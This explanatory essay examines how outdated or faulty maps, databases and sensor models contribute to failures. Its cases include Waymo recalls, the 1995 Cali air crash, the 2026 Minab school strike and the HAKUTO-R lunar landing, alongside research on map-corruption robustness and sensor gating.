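On 21 May 2024, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. The car had no passengers and nobody was hurt. In the following month the company recalled the software and map of 672 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), its filing with the US road safety regulator, lists four conditions that had to hold together for such a collision to occur:

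1. A pole or similar permanent object stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between the object and the driveable surface.
2. The perception system gave the object a low damage score.
3. The object was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car react and steer clear.

The filing does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. If so, the map could have kept the car away from the pole by marking the space around it as closed to traffic, and perception could have done so by identifying the pole as dangerous to hit. The collision required both to fail. Even if both failed, a parked car or a bin beside the pole could have hidden the problem by making the vehicle steer around that object and the pole together.

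Faults that need several conditions at once can be hard to find in testing. If each of the four conditions held independently on 1 in 20 pullovers (an invented figure), all four would coincide once in 160,000 pullovers. But conditions like these tend to occur together. In an alley where every pole stands inside the road and the map lacks every hard edge, the first condition always holds, so all four would coincide once in 8,000 pullovers. The affected versions dated back to March 2022, and only the one collision appears in the filing.

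Waymo named the map as a separate recalled component alongside the software, so the defect lay in the combination of the two. To fix it, Waymo updated the software to improve its response to poles and updated the map to add hard road edges near them. Every affected vehicle had both updates by 6 June, four days before the filing date.

Waymo said the map update was meant to ensure that the map met the company's own specifications near poles. The specifications therefore already existed, and at least one place on the map did not meet them. Waymo marked the form's field for the cause of the defect as not reported, and the filing does not give the number of poles that lacked an edge.

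### Flight 965 and the two beacons called R

On 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757, was descending towards Cali, Colombia, in a long valley between mountains. The controller offered the crew a more direct approach from the north, which used a radio beacon called Rozo. On the approach chart, Rozo's identifier was R. The aircraft's navigation database had the beacons in the right places, but entering R in the flight management computer selected Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá about 130 miles east-northeast of Cali.

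The *Cali Accident Report* (1996) by Aeronautica Civil, Colombia's aviation authority, explains why pilots could not select the Rozo beacon by typing R. The Colombian government had assigned the letter R to both the Rozo and Bogotá beacons. Jeppesen, which supplied the database, followed an industry standard under which two entries could not share a name. The database normally distinguishes beacons by combining the identifier with a country code, but these two were in the same country. Jeppesen entered the larger airports first, so the Bogotá beacon took the letter R, and the computer rejected Rozo when staff tried to enter it under the same letter. The standard allowed them to use the beacon's full name instead, so a pilot who wanted Rozo had to type ROZO.

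Investigators reproduced the selection in a simulator at Boeing. Typing R brought up a list of beacons in order of distance from the aircraft, with Romeo first. Rozo was not on the list. A pilot who assumed that the nearest R was the local beacon would have wrongly picked the top entry. When the investigators selected R, a dashed line on the map display pointed east-northeast, and when they executed the command, the simulated aircraft turned that way.

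On the real flight, the aircraft turned left and flew roughly east for about a minute while still descending. The crew then realised they were off course and turned right, back towards the extended centreline of the runway. On this path, the aircraft hit a mountain at about 8,900 feet. The ground proximity alarm had started 13 seconds before the voice recording ended. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died.

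The investigators also recovered the positions stored in the flight computer. All were within 0.1 mile of those in the industry's navigational data, except for the runway, where the display and the database referred to different points along its length. Anyone who had checked each beacon's coordinates against the ground would have found nothing wrong. The fault showed up only when someone compared the database with the chart the pilots were reading. According to the report, Jeppesen had supplied both.

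Aeronautica Civil nevertheless concluded that the crew's actions caused the accident. The crew accepted the new runway without enough time to prepare, and they continued the approach despite growing signs of trouble. One pilot executed the turn towards Romeo without verifying the selection or getting the other's approval, though the airline's procedures required both. The agency also found that nobody had told the crew that R had two meanings. Jeppesen pointed out that its manual explained most of the naming rules, but that explanation did not amount to a warning about this beacon.

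The Aviation Safety Network reproduces the official list of contributing factors, which includes the different naming convention and the logic of the flight computer. When a pilot selected a direct route, the computer removed intermediate points from the display. The FAA's page on the accident, *Boeing 757-223*, explains that the captain had earlier entered a direct route to Cali. This removed Rozo from the displayed flight path, along with Tulua, the next point at which the crew had to report. If both points had stayed on the display, the crew might have noticed that the new course led away from them.

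### Experiments with altered road maps

Accident reports can show that a map error contributed to a crash, but not how strongly an automated system usually depends on its map. Researchers have studied this dependence by deliberately damaging road maps and running prediction or planning software on them. A trajectory predictor forecasts where nearby vehicles will go over the next few seconds. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, explains that a high-definition (HD) map improves these forecasts by limiting them to plausible paths. The same limits make the forecasts sensitive to errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own position, which shift the whole map relative to the traffic.

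*Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested predictors after deleting up to 10 per cent of the map locations near the path each vehicle actually took. It measured how far the best of several forecasts was from the true path, on average and at its end. These errors rose several-fold for two existing predictors, DenseTNT and PRIME, and by 20 to 30 per cent for the paper's own predictor. The paper attributes the smaller rise to extra forecasts that do not have to follow the map. The deletions were all near the true path, where they do the most damage, so deleting the same 10 per cent across the whole map would probably have mattered less.

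*Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* (2024) used maps that software draws from sensor data during the drive. Earlier mapping software gave predictors no estimate of how uncertain each map element was. The researchers added this estimate and fed it to several predictors. Prediction accuracy improved by up to 15 per cent, and training converged up to 50 per cent faster. These are the best results among many combinations of mapping and prediction software, so the typical gain was smaller.

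Two years later, most predictors still lacked this information, according to *Uncertainty Matters* (2026). They typically forecast several possible movements for each vehicle but treat the map as fixed. If the mapping software wrongly reports a sharp bend, a predictor can correctly infer that a car will follow its lane and still forecast that it will take a bend that does not exist. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) gives the predictor estimates of uncertainty about both where a map element is and what it is.

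Uncertainty estimates for a hand-built map help only if its makers know which entries are doubtful. The 30 cm allowance for errors in the floor plan would have helped the cart. NGA had no warning that its satellite image might be wrong, and in 2009 it would probably have estimated the uncertainty in the reef's position at a few hundred metres at most.

Some systems use a stored map only as a starting point and correct it with their sensors. *NavMapFusion* (2025) tests one that combines an ordinary navigation map with sensor data to draw a detailed map. The researchers deleted lines from the navigation map at random. When more than 70 per cent were missing, the system drew less accurate maps than it did with no navigation map. It had in effect learned to treat a gap in the map as evidence that nothing was there, so it sometimes left out parts of the road that its sensors could see. Deleting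 10 per cent of the lines during training made it more robust to gaps and kept its accuracy competitive when the map was complete.

Randomly deleting map elements during training does not prepare a system for a map that is complete but misaligned with the world. *D2HDMap* (2026) therefore trains its mapping software with random shifts and rotations of the stored map. The paper notes that an earlier method simulated shifts but not rotations, and that rotations can badly misalign distant elements.

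A predictor can also rely too little on its map. *Path Diffuser* (2025) describes a program that generates realistic traffic for simulators, and tests whether the generated vehicles follow the roads after their shapes are changed. The comparison models often produced straight paths regardless of the new road. The altered map was correct in this test, so ignoring it was an error. A model that ignores its map will look robust when researchers corrupt the map, so tests with false maps should also include unfamiliar but correct ones.

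Map errors did little harm in *Online Navigation Refinement* (2025). Its system takes a route on an ordinary road map and works out which of the lanes seen by the car's sensors belong to it. The researchers distorted the road map in three ways and scored the result on two sets of data:

| Change to the road map | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 44.8 |
| Each element jittered by 20 per cent | 77.5 | 44.1 |
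| 30 per cent of elements missing | 75.5 | 43.1 |
| Whole map shifted by 50 per cent | 74.6 | 41.4 |

This is probably because the sensors locate the lanes, and the stored map only has to show which road to take. Shifting the whole map caused the largest loss, and it is also the change most like the misplaced reef.

A planner that works from the map alone has no such protection. *NavOne* (2026) tests one that follows instructions in ordinary language by planning a whole route on a top-down map. The researchers mislabelled some areas, switched others between free and occupied, and added noise to the colours. With all three at the 30 per cent level, the success rate fell from 47.1 to 29.7 per cent. A version trained with 10 per cent noise did better at every level of corruption and no worse on clean maps. However, the corruption was random, so the wrong areas were still surrounded by correct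 ones. A planner can learn to compensate for scattered errors, but it cannot recover in the same way when a whole region of the map is wrong in the same way.

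## Maps and databases that have gone out of date

Tubbataha Reef doesn't move, so a correct chart of it stays correct for a very long time. Records of roads and buildings, however, become outdated when a crew repaints a junction or an owner turns an office into a clinic. How much this matters depends on how quickly the records go out of date and whether updates reach the copy the system uses.

### How the chance of a stale entry grows

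Suppose the roads in a region change at an average rate of c changes per kilometre per year, and each change happens independently of the others. A route of L km whose survey is t years old will then have had cLt changes on average. To find the probability of no change at all, divide the route and the elapsed time into n small pieces, each with room for at most one change. Each piece escapes change with probability 1 − cLt/n, so all of them escape with probability (1 − cLt/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches exp(−cLt), and therefore:

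P(at least one change) = 1 − exp(−cLt)

With the invented figures c = 0.05 and L = 20, a survey 60 days old has t = 60/365, or 0.164 years. The expected number of changes, cLt, is also 0.164, so the chance of at least one is about 15 per cent. That chance is 2 per cent a week after the survey and 63 per cent after a year. To keep it below 1 per cent, the operator would have to resurvey the route about every three and a half days.

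If the operator resurveys every 60 days, most trips use a map less than 60 days old. Averaged over the whole cycle, a trip has a 7.8 per cent chance of encountering at least one change.

A map of a city's whole road network goes out of date much faster than a map of one route, and a map that large is almost always wrong somewhere. At the same rate of change, 1,000 km of road will have had 8.2 changes on average in the 60 days after a survey, and the chance that every entry is still correct is about 1 in 3,700.

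The operator has to estimate c, for example by surveying the same roads twice or by running change-detection software on recordings from passing vehicles. The operator also has to define what counts as a change. If a moved bus-stop sign counts as much as a new concrete barrier, the formula will overstate the danger.

### Why changes cluster

The formula assumes that changes are independent and equally likely everywhere. Neither is true of roads, because one construction project usually alters many things in one place.

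Suppose the rate of 0.05 comes from counting changed map entries, but the entries change in batches of ten because each project moves lane lines, signs and kerbs together. Projects then occur at a rate of 0.005 per km per year. If each project lies entirely on one route, the chance that a 20 km route has changed within 60 days is 1.6 per cent, about a tenth of the formula's answer. But a car that meets a change meets ten wrong entries at once. Checking an entry against its neighbours would expose a single error, but it may not expose these because the neighbours are wrong too.

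Rates also vary between districts. Suppose 90 per cent of routes run through quiet areas with a rate of 0.01 and 10 per cent run through an area of heavy construction with a rate of 0.41. The average is still 0.05, but the chance of a change within 60 days is about 3 per cent on a quiet route and 74 per cent on a route through the construction area. The formula's 15 per cent is far from both. An operator who resurveyed every road on the same schedule would waste most of the effort on quiet streets.

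Failures also cluster across a fleet when its cars share a route. If 1,000 cars each drive a different route, and each route has an independent 15 per cent chance of a change, about 150 cars will meet one. If all 1,000 drive the same route, there is an 85 per cent chance that none of them meets a change and a 15 per cent chance that all of them do. The average is 150 in both cases, but on a shared route one small map error can affect all 1,000 cars before anybody corrects it.

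### The strike on the school in Minab

In the formula, t is the age of the information in the record that the system uses, even if someone else saw the change long ago. NGA kept distributing the wrong position of the reef for about two years after obtaining the right one. In Minab, a town in southern Iran, the delay was apparently much longer.

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an Iranian elementary school. Reported death tolls differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, gives 168 civilians dead. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gives 168 students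 and 14 teachers.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. ARY News, relaying a New York Times report from March, writes that the school got a separation barrier and its own entrance in 2016. People briefed on the Pentagon's preliminary investigation said that US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, still produced the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The intended target was a nearby installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

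Commercial satellite images analysed for the Los Angeles Times account suggest that builders had finished the dividing walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said that the site operated openly as a school, but the target record still classified it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. If these dates are right, the record had been out of date for about nine years.

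Unlike the error with the misplaced reef, this one was in an outdated description of what stood at the target, so checking the missile's accuracy could not have revealed it. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the coordinates were wrong.

The Los Angeles Times cites a Bloomberg report from June that an analyst detected changes to the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them. The analyst used a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. If so, the information needed to question the record existed about seven years before the strike but never reached the people choosing targets.

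The role of artificial intelligence is disputed. Centcom used Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs for military commanders. Staff entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on the software's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

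Both statements can be true, because software can process a wrong record as designed while its users assume that it has checked the record. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but that users of such tools often develop a working understanding that differs from the contract. According to one person familiar with the matter, Palantir added functions after the strike that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have already caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore possible to build, but it might not have caught this record, particularly if the analyst's remarks had remained in a separate system.

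The officials described other causes too. The order for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise targets, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

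Even a low rate of staleness produces errors in a long list of targets. If one site in a thousand changed its use each year and the records were five years old, a list of 1,000 sites would contain about five with the wrong use. A planner who checked 50 sites at random would have about a 23 per cent chance of finding any of the five, so the only dependable protection is to look at every site again shortly before acting.

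According to the Los Angeles Times, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's report is not legally binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

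The Pentagon had not published its own full report as of 21 September 2026, although officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, had described a separate delay to an intelligence review of the attack. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials who said they could share only part of what they knew. Hindustan Times credits the same account to Bloomberg, so its version is not independent confirmation. The satellite images are firmer evidence because people outside the government can examine them. They show that the site had changed, but not who knew about it or how much anybody relied on Maven.

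### Flooded roads and closed lanes in Waymo's 2026 recalls

People had years to correct the Minab record. Other changes begin and end between two surveys, so the map is wrong for a time even though it matches both surveys.

The age of the survey hardly matters for temporary closures. If closures begin at a rate of k per km per year and each lasts d years, a route of L km has kLd closures in force at any moment on average. With invented figures of k = 0.5, L = 20 and a duration of eight hours, kLd is about 0.009, so a little under 1 per cent of trips at random times would meet a closure. Even a survey from the day before would not help, so the car needs current information from its own sensors, the road authority or other vehicles.

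Waymo recalled its driverless cars in 2026 because of two kinds of short-lived change, floods and freeway closures. The flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes an empty car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas, and reports that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt.

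The stored map presumably showed an ordinary road, which it was on most days. The car's sensors had already detected the discrepancy, but the car did not respond adequately. Either a fresher map or a better response could have prevented the accident.

Maps were nevertheless part of the interim remedy. On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from higher-speed roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. The map update in the 2024 recall over utility poles had added missing road edges, whereas the flood changes restricted where the cars could go. These restrictions could apply to a road while it was still dry, when a camera would have no flooding to detect.

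In its letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required an amended report describing it. The April restrictions apparently didn't cover every street at risk. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

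Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones covered 3,871 vehicles. On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone, and five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had new operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

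Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes these incidents to a failure to recognise the construction zone, to wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both. It does not describe them as failures of an old map. A passenger in one of the May incidents told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that there were construction signs and lights and that the car sped up.

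Better records could still have helped in Phoenix, because the filing describes those construction zones as planned in advance. In the version NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols" without much detail. According to the amended version of 2 July, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. All vehicles had this software by 29 June. Separate operational changes better identify planned construction zones and allow more help from remote staff if a car enters one.

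Failures can also cluster. Twelve of the recall's 13 events happened on two days, 19 April and 18 May. It is unclear from the filing whether the cars on each day entered the same closure, but a single closure on a busy freeway can produce several incidents within hours.

The problem continued after the June software. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes a further recall, 26E086, of 4,488 vehicles. The recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the ban covers testing as well as ordinary operation and will last until Waymo shows that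 its corrections work. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide.

Waymo filed the recall on 19 November and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A second recall filed the same day concerned how the cars respond to people directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed an update for that problem on 6 November. Neither Waymo in its statement nor Rivers in describing the documents attributes the freeway incidents to an outdated map. Their accounts do show that the cars could still miss a closure after Waymo had corrected their recognition of earlier ones.

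### The argument for driving without stored maps

If a car has to recognise closures that no survey could have recorded, it may seem pointless to give it an HD map at all. Elon Musk argued in this direction at a Tesla investor event in April 2019, when he said that dependence on high-precision lane maps makes a system brittle. Tesla's cars still use an ordinary navigation map to choose a route, so the dispute concerns only the HD map. Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

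1. Every large HD map is out of date somewhere, and the car can't know in advance where.
2. The car must therefore be able to drive safely at any place where the map is wrong.
3. To do so, it must be able to recognise the road's layout with its sensors alone, wherever it goes.
4. A car that can do this has no need of an HD map.
5. A map that the car doesn't need costs money to maintain and can mislead it, so the developers should leave it out.

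Calculations of how quickly maps go out of date support the argument's starting point. It is also reasonable to demand that a car be safe wherever its map is wrong, but meeting that demand takes less than the argument assumes. A car that notices a conflict between its map and the road can slow down, stop somewhere safe or ask a remote operator for help. To do this, it has to detect that something is wrong, which is easier than working out the correct layout of an unfamiliar junction at full speed. Neither detecting the conflict nor responding safely is trivial, though. A car may fail to notice the conflict and carry on, or it may stop in a live freeway lane and create a new danger.

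A car that can manage without a map still benefits from having one, because the map supplies what sensors cannot see, such as a lane that ends beyond a bend, markings under snow or a stop sign behind a parked truck. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, and the truck hides the sign until the car is 20 m away. To stop in time, the car has to brake at v²/(2 × 20), or 4.9 m/s². With the sign on its map, it can start braking 33 m away, at a gentle 3 m/s². This leaves more margin if the road is wet or another driver is following too closely.

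A map can show that the road bends behind a wall, but not that a car has broken down there. So even a car with a perfect map has to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. It also can't ignore a cone in front of it just because the map shows a clear road.

A map can also serve as a second source of evidence. In a hypothetical example, sensors miss one stop sign in 1,000 and the map lacks one in 100. If the errors are independent and the car stops whenever either source shows a sign, it misses one sign in 100,000, but it also stops unnecessarily wherever the map still contains a sign that workers have removed. If the car instead follows the map whenever the two sources differ, it misses one sign in 100, ten times as many as with sensors alone. Whether the map improves safety therefore depends heavily on what the car does when the sources differ.

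The two errors tend to occur together, though, as did the conditions behind the utility-pole collision. Roadworks make the map out of date, and they also make sensing harder, because the crew covers old lane markings, puts up temporary signs and narrows the lanes.

Cost is a stronger argument against stored maps than safety is. An HD map restricts a service to places that somebody has surveyed and keeps surveying, while a car that relies only on its sensors could in principle go anywhere. This is a reason to build cars that can drive without a map, but those cars can still use a good map where one exists. A map was useful in Waymo's flood recall, for example, because it was one of the places where the company could enter a restriction on the same day.

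### Outdated maps as a starting point

One compromise, used in *NavMapFusion*, is to give the car the old map as a prior, a first guess that it corrects with its sensors. Sun, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Mind the map!* (2023). Earlier software for drawing maps during the drive mostly did not use HD maps of the same place, even though an imperfect one was often available.

MapEX builds on software that starts with a set of empty slots and uses camera images to fill each with a map element, such as a lane divider, or leave it unused. MapEX fills some of the slots with elements from the old map before it processes the images. It can then keep, move or drop each of these elements and use the remaining slots for anything new. During training, the researchers paired old elements with their counterparts on the correct map, so that the system learned to correct them instead of finding them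 from scratch.

They had no collection of real outdated maps, so they made some from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. They deleted half the pedestrian crossings and lane dividers, added some crossings that did not exist and slightly warped what remained. In a variant of this test, the system received the correct map half the time, as it might in a city where many streets have stayed the same. They also tried maps with only the road boundaries and maps with every element in roughly the right place.

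Every kind of old map produced better results than sensors alone. The best-known figure, a 38 per cent improvement over the software MapEX is based on, comes from the maps with slightly misplaced elements, not the outdated ones. The researchers made each old map by altering the correct map, so a system could score well by copying the unaltered parts. Such copying is useful for a car because most of an old map is usually still right. But the score is an average, which can hide errors in the few elements that have changed.

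The damage was also random, as in the *NavOne* test, whereas a construction project changes the crossing, lanes and kerb of a junction together. Later systems train on a wider range of damage, such as the random deletions in *NavMapFusion* and the rotations in *D2HDMap*, but both are still artificial.

*ArgoTweak* (2025) is a dataset that combines sensor recordings and current maps with realistic older versions of those maps, and labels each difference from the present road separately. In the paper's experiments, models trained on these older versions transferred to real conditions better than models trained on randomly altered maps. The labels also let researchers score changed and unchanged elements separately, so that correct results on many unchanged lane lines don't mask a failure to detect a new barrier.

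## Sensor models: what the system expects its instruments to report

A car that corrects an outdated map with its sensors uses a sensor model to decide how much each reading should count against the map. Engineers use such models both to interpret real readings while a system operates and to generate artificial readings in a simulator, and the same formula can do both. If the model is wrong, the system can discard a correct reading during operation, and the simulator can generate training data for perception software that no real sensor would produce.

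### Likelihoods and gates

In operation, the system has the reading, z, and wants to know the state, x. The sensor model supplies the likelihood p(z|x), which is how probable the reading would be if the state were x. Bayes' rule combines it with p(x), the system's estimate before the reading:

p(x|z) ∝ p(z|x) p(x)

The likelihood for the cart's laser is a normal distribution around the true distance with a standard deviation of 2 cm. A reading of 4.03 m is about a third as probable from a wall at 4.00 m as from one at 4.03 m, so it shifts the estimate only slightly. A reading of 3.10 m is 45 standard deviations from 4.00 m, so its probability under the formula is practically zero. The formula has no term for workers, although one standing in the aisle would easily produce that reading.

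Engineers often add a gate so that one absurd reading can't drag the estimate far off. The gate discards a reading if

|z − expected| > kσ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the reading and its expected value. It combines the sensor's noise with the uncertainty of the system's own estimate. The engineer chooses k, often 3. If the errors are normally distributed, a gate with k = 3 discards about one good reading in 370. A sensor that reports ten times a second would lose one about every 37 seconds, which hardly matters because the next reading arrives a tenth of a second later. The gate also discards readings caused by stray echoes and electrical faults. But as with the cart's misplaced wall, it can also discard a correct reading because the expected value is wrong.

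### An invented descent over a cliff

Suppose a lander is descending at 30 m/s over a high plain, at an estimated 6,000 m above the ground. (The numbers are invented.) A rangefinder measures the distance to the ground, and an inertial unit tracks the lander's motion by adding up its accelerations. The errors in the estimate and the rangefinder reading are independent, with standard deviations of 40 m and 30 m. The difference between the two therefore has a standard deviation σ of √(40² + 30²) = 50 m. With k = 3, the gate rejects any reading more than 150 m from the estimate.

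The lander crosses the edge of a cliff, and the ground below it drops by 3,000 m. The rangefinder correctly reports 9,000 m. That is 60σ from the estimate, so the gate rejects it, and would have done so even with k raised to 5 or 10. The inertial unit can't sense the ground, so the estimate continues to fall, from 6,000 m to 5,700 m ten seconds later. The rangefinder then reports about 8,700 m, and the gate rejects that too.

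Without corrections, the estimate also drifts. If the lander is descending at 29 m/s but the inertial unit measures 30 m/s, the error grows by a metre every second. After 200 seconds, the estimated altitude is zero, but the lander is still 3,200 m above the ground. The gate has rejected every reading since the cliff, although all of them were correct, because it compares each one with an estimate that only those readings could have corrected.

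The first rejection looks sensible if the only alternative to a working sensor over level ground is a broken one. Suppose that one reading in a million comes from a broken rangefinder, which shows any value between 0 and 10 km with equal probability. The probability of a false reading within half a metre of 9,000 m is then one in ten billion. A working rangefinder over level ground is far less likely than that to be out by 60σ, so a fault is the better explanation. Now suppose the model also allows one reading in a thousand to follow a cliff, where the ground level can change by anything up to 5 km up or down. A cliff is then a thousand times more likely than a fault to explain the reading.

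There are several remedies, each with a drawback. One is to let σ grow while the gate is rejecting readings, which gradually widens the gate. If σ grows only enough to allow for an inertial drift of about 1 m/s, it reaches roughly 206 m after 200 seconds. The gate then extends about 620 m on each side, which is still far too narrow. If the engineers also allow for unknown terrain and let σ grow by 20 m every second, the gate admits the rangefinder after about 48 seconds, at an estimated altitude of 4,550 m. But by then it would also admit a faulty reading 2 km out, and that single reading would get more than 99 per cent of the weight because the estimate has become so uncertain.

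The software could instead readmit the sensor after 20 rejected readings in a row that agree with one another after correction for the descent. At ten readings a second this takes two seconds, in which the lander drops 60 m. This delay is acceptable at an altitude of 6 km but not at 50 m. The rule would also readmit a rangefinder with a constant offset, because its readings also agree with one another.

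If a second sensor, such as a radar altimeter, also reports 9,000 m, the estimate is probably wrong. The software has to compare the two sensors directly, because if each has its own gate around the same wrong estimate, both gates will reject correct readings. The second sensor also adds mass, power consumption and cost.

Engineers can also include the cliff in the model by storing a terrain map of the route, so that the expected reading jumps to 9,000 m at the edge. This protects the lander only on routes they have mapped, and it requires an accurate estimate of the lander's horizontal position. At a ground speed of 100 m/s, a position error of 500 m puts the expected jump five seconds too early or too late.

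### The loss of HAKUTO-R Mission 1

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander in much the same way. The lander began its descent from an altitude of about 100 km on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. According to the company's analysis of the flight data, published a month later (ispace, 2023), the measured altitude rose sharply as the lander passed over a cliff about 3 km high, the rim of a crater. The measurement differed from the estimated altitude by more than the software allowed, so the software classified the reading as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor's altitude data from then on.

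The lander completed its planned deceleration and was vertical, moving at less than 1 m/s. Its estimated altitude was zero, but its true altitude was about 5 km. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. At 1 m/s, descending the remaining 5 km would have taken about 83 minutes. SpaceNews gives an impact speed of more than 100 m/s, which fits a fall of several kilometres in the Moon's gravity.

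The rim accounts for only 3 km of the 5 km error, and the company's release does not explain the rest. Drift in the uncorrected estimate and lower ground further along the route may both have contributed.

The system rejected the rangefinder's readings by design. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said at a briefing covered by SpaceNews that this was meant to make the control system more robust to a failed sensor. The rangefinder had not failed, and its measurements had agreed with the altitude calculated from the inertial unit until the lander reached the rim. The American company Draper developed the software, but Ujiie accepted the blame on ispace's behalf because the failure was linked to requirements ispace had set.

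The company had run numerous landing simulations before the flight, but it later concluded that they had not adequately included the lunar environment along the route. It said a major contributing factor was a decision to change the landing site after the critical design review, when engineers settle a detailed design. The site moved from Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, to the inside of Atlas Crater, so the lander had to cross the crater's rim.

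ispace says only that the landing site changed after the February 2021 review, which could mean any time in the 22 months before the December 2022 launch. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, says the site was chosen just a month before launch, and that this is why the simulations, which used real terrain data, did not reveal the fault. Both accounts can be true, but a month would have left far less time for new tests. Before the flight, ispace announced Atlas as the primary site and listed Lacus Somniorum among the alternatives.

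The filter might have worked well over the plain. Nobody had changed the software's assumptions about altitude, but the new route crossed terrain outside their scope. A rule for accepting rejected readings again if they agreed with one another might have saved the lander, since the rangefinder presumably kept reporting consistent altitudes after the lander passed the rim.

The company's second lander crashed in June 2025 for a different reason. ispace (2025) traced the failure to the hardware of the laser rangefinder, which began to deliver valid measurements too late for the lander to slow down. The investigators ruled out the guidance software and incorrect sensor mounting as causes. They thought the rangefinder had probably deteriorated in flight or performed worse than expected from the start. jatan.space's *Moon Monday #228* reports that correct readings began only when the lander was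 about a kilometre above the surface, and that ispace had switched to a different rangefinder because the vendor had discontinued the earlier model. Ujiie had said before the landing that the company had modified its software after the first crash, according to Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*. A better gate could not have helped here, because a gate can only accept or reject readings that the system receives.

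### What simulated sensors leave out

A simulator uses its sensor model in the opposite direction, to turn the exact state it already contains into a plausible reading. A simple formula can omit a lot, as it does for lidar, the laser scanner on most driverless cars. Lidar sends out pulses of light and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 m, so the surface is 30 m away. Most simulators draw a straight line for each pulse and return the distance to the first surface the line meets.

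*Towards Zero Domain Gap* (Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a real lidar pulse may produce no return or more than one. The sensor reports nothing when the returning light is too weak. For a target smaller than the beam, the received power falls with the fourth power of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves a sixteenth. Dark materials and shallow angles weaken the return further. A pulse can return more than once when part of its light passes through glass or leaves and reflects from something behind. Light may also bounce between metal surfaces and produce points where no object exists.

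A spinning lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings. A car moving at 30 m/s travels 3 m in that time, so it can appear stretched or squashed. A simulator that freezes the traffic during each scan does not reproduce this distortion.

Simulated cameras have similar gaps. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that many simulators built for speed use an ideal pinhole camera, without lens flare, coloured fringes or the distortion caused by recording an image row by row. Other simulators trace rays of light to produce photorealistic images, but these don't capture the real world's full variability. Depth measurements and point clouds usually have a smaller reality gap than colour images, so developers often train robots on them instead.

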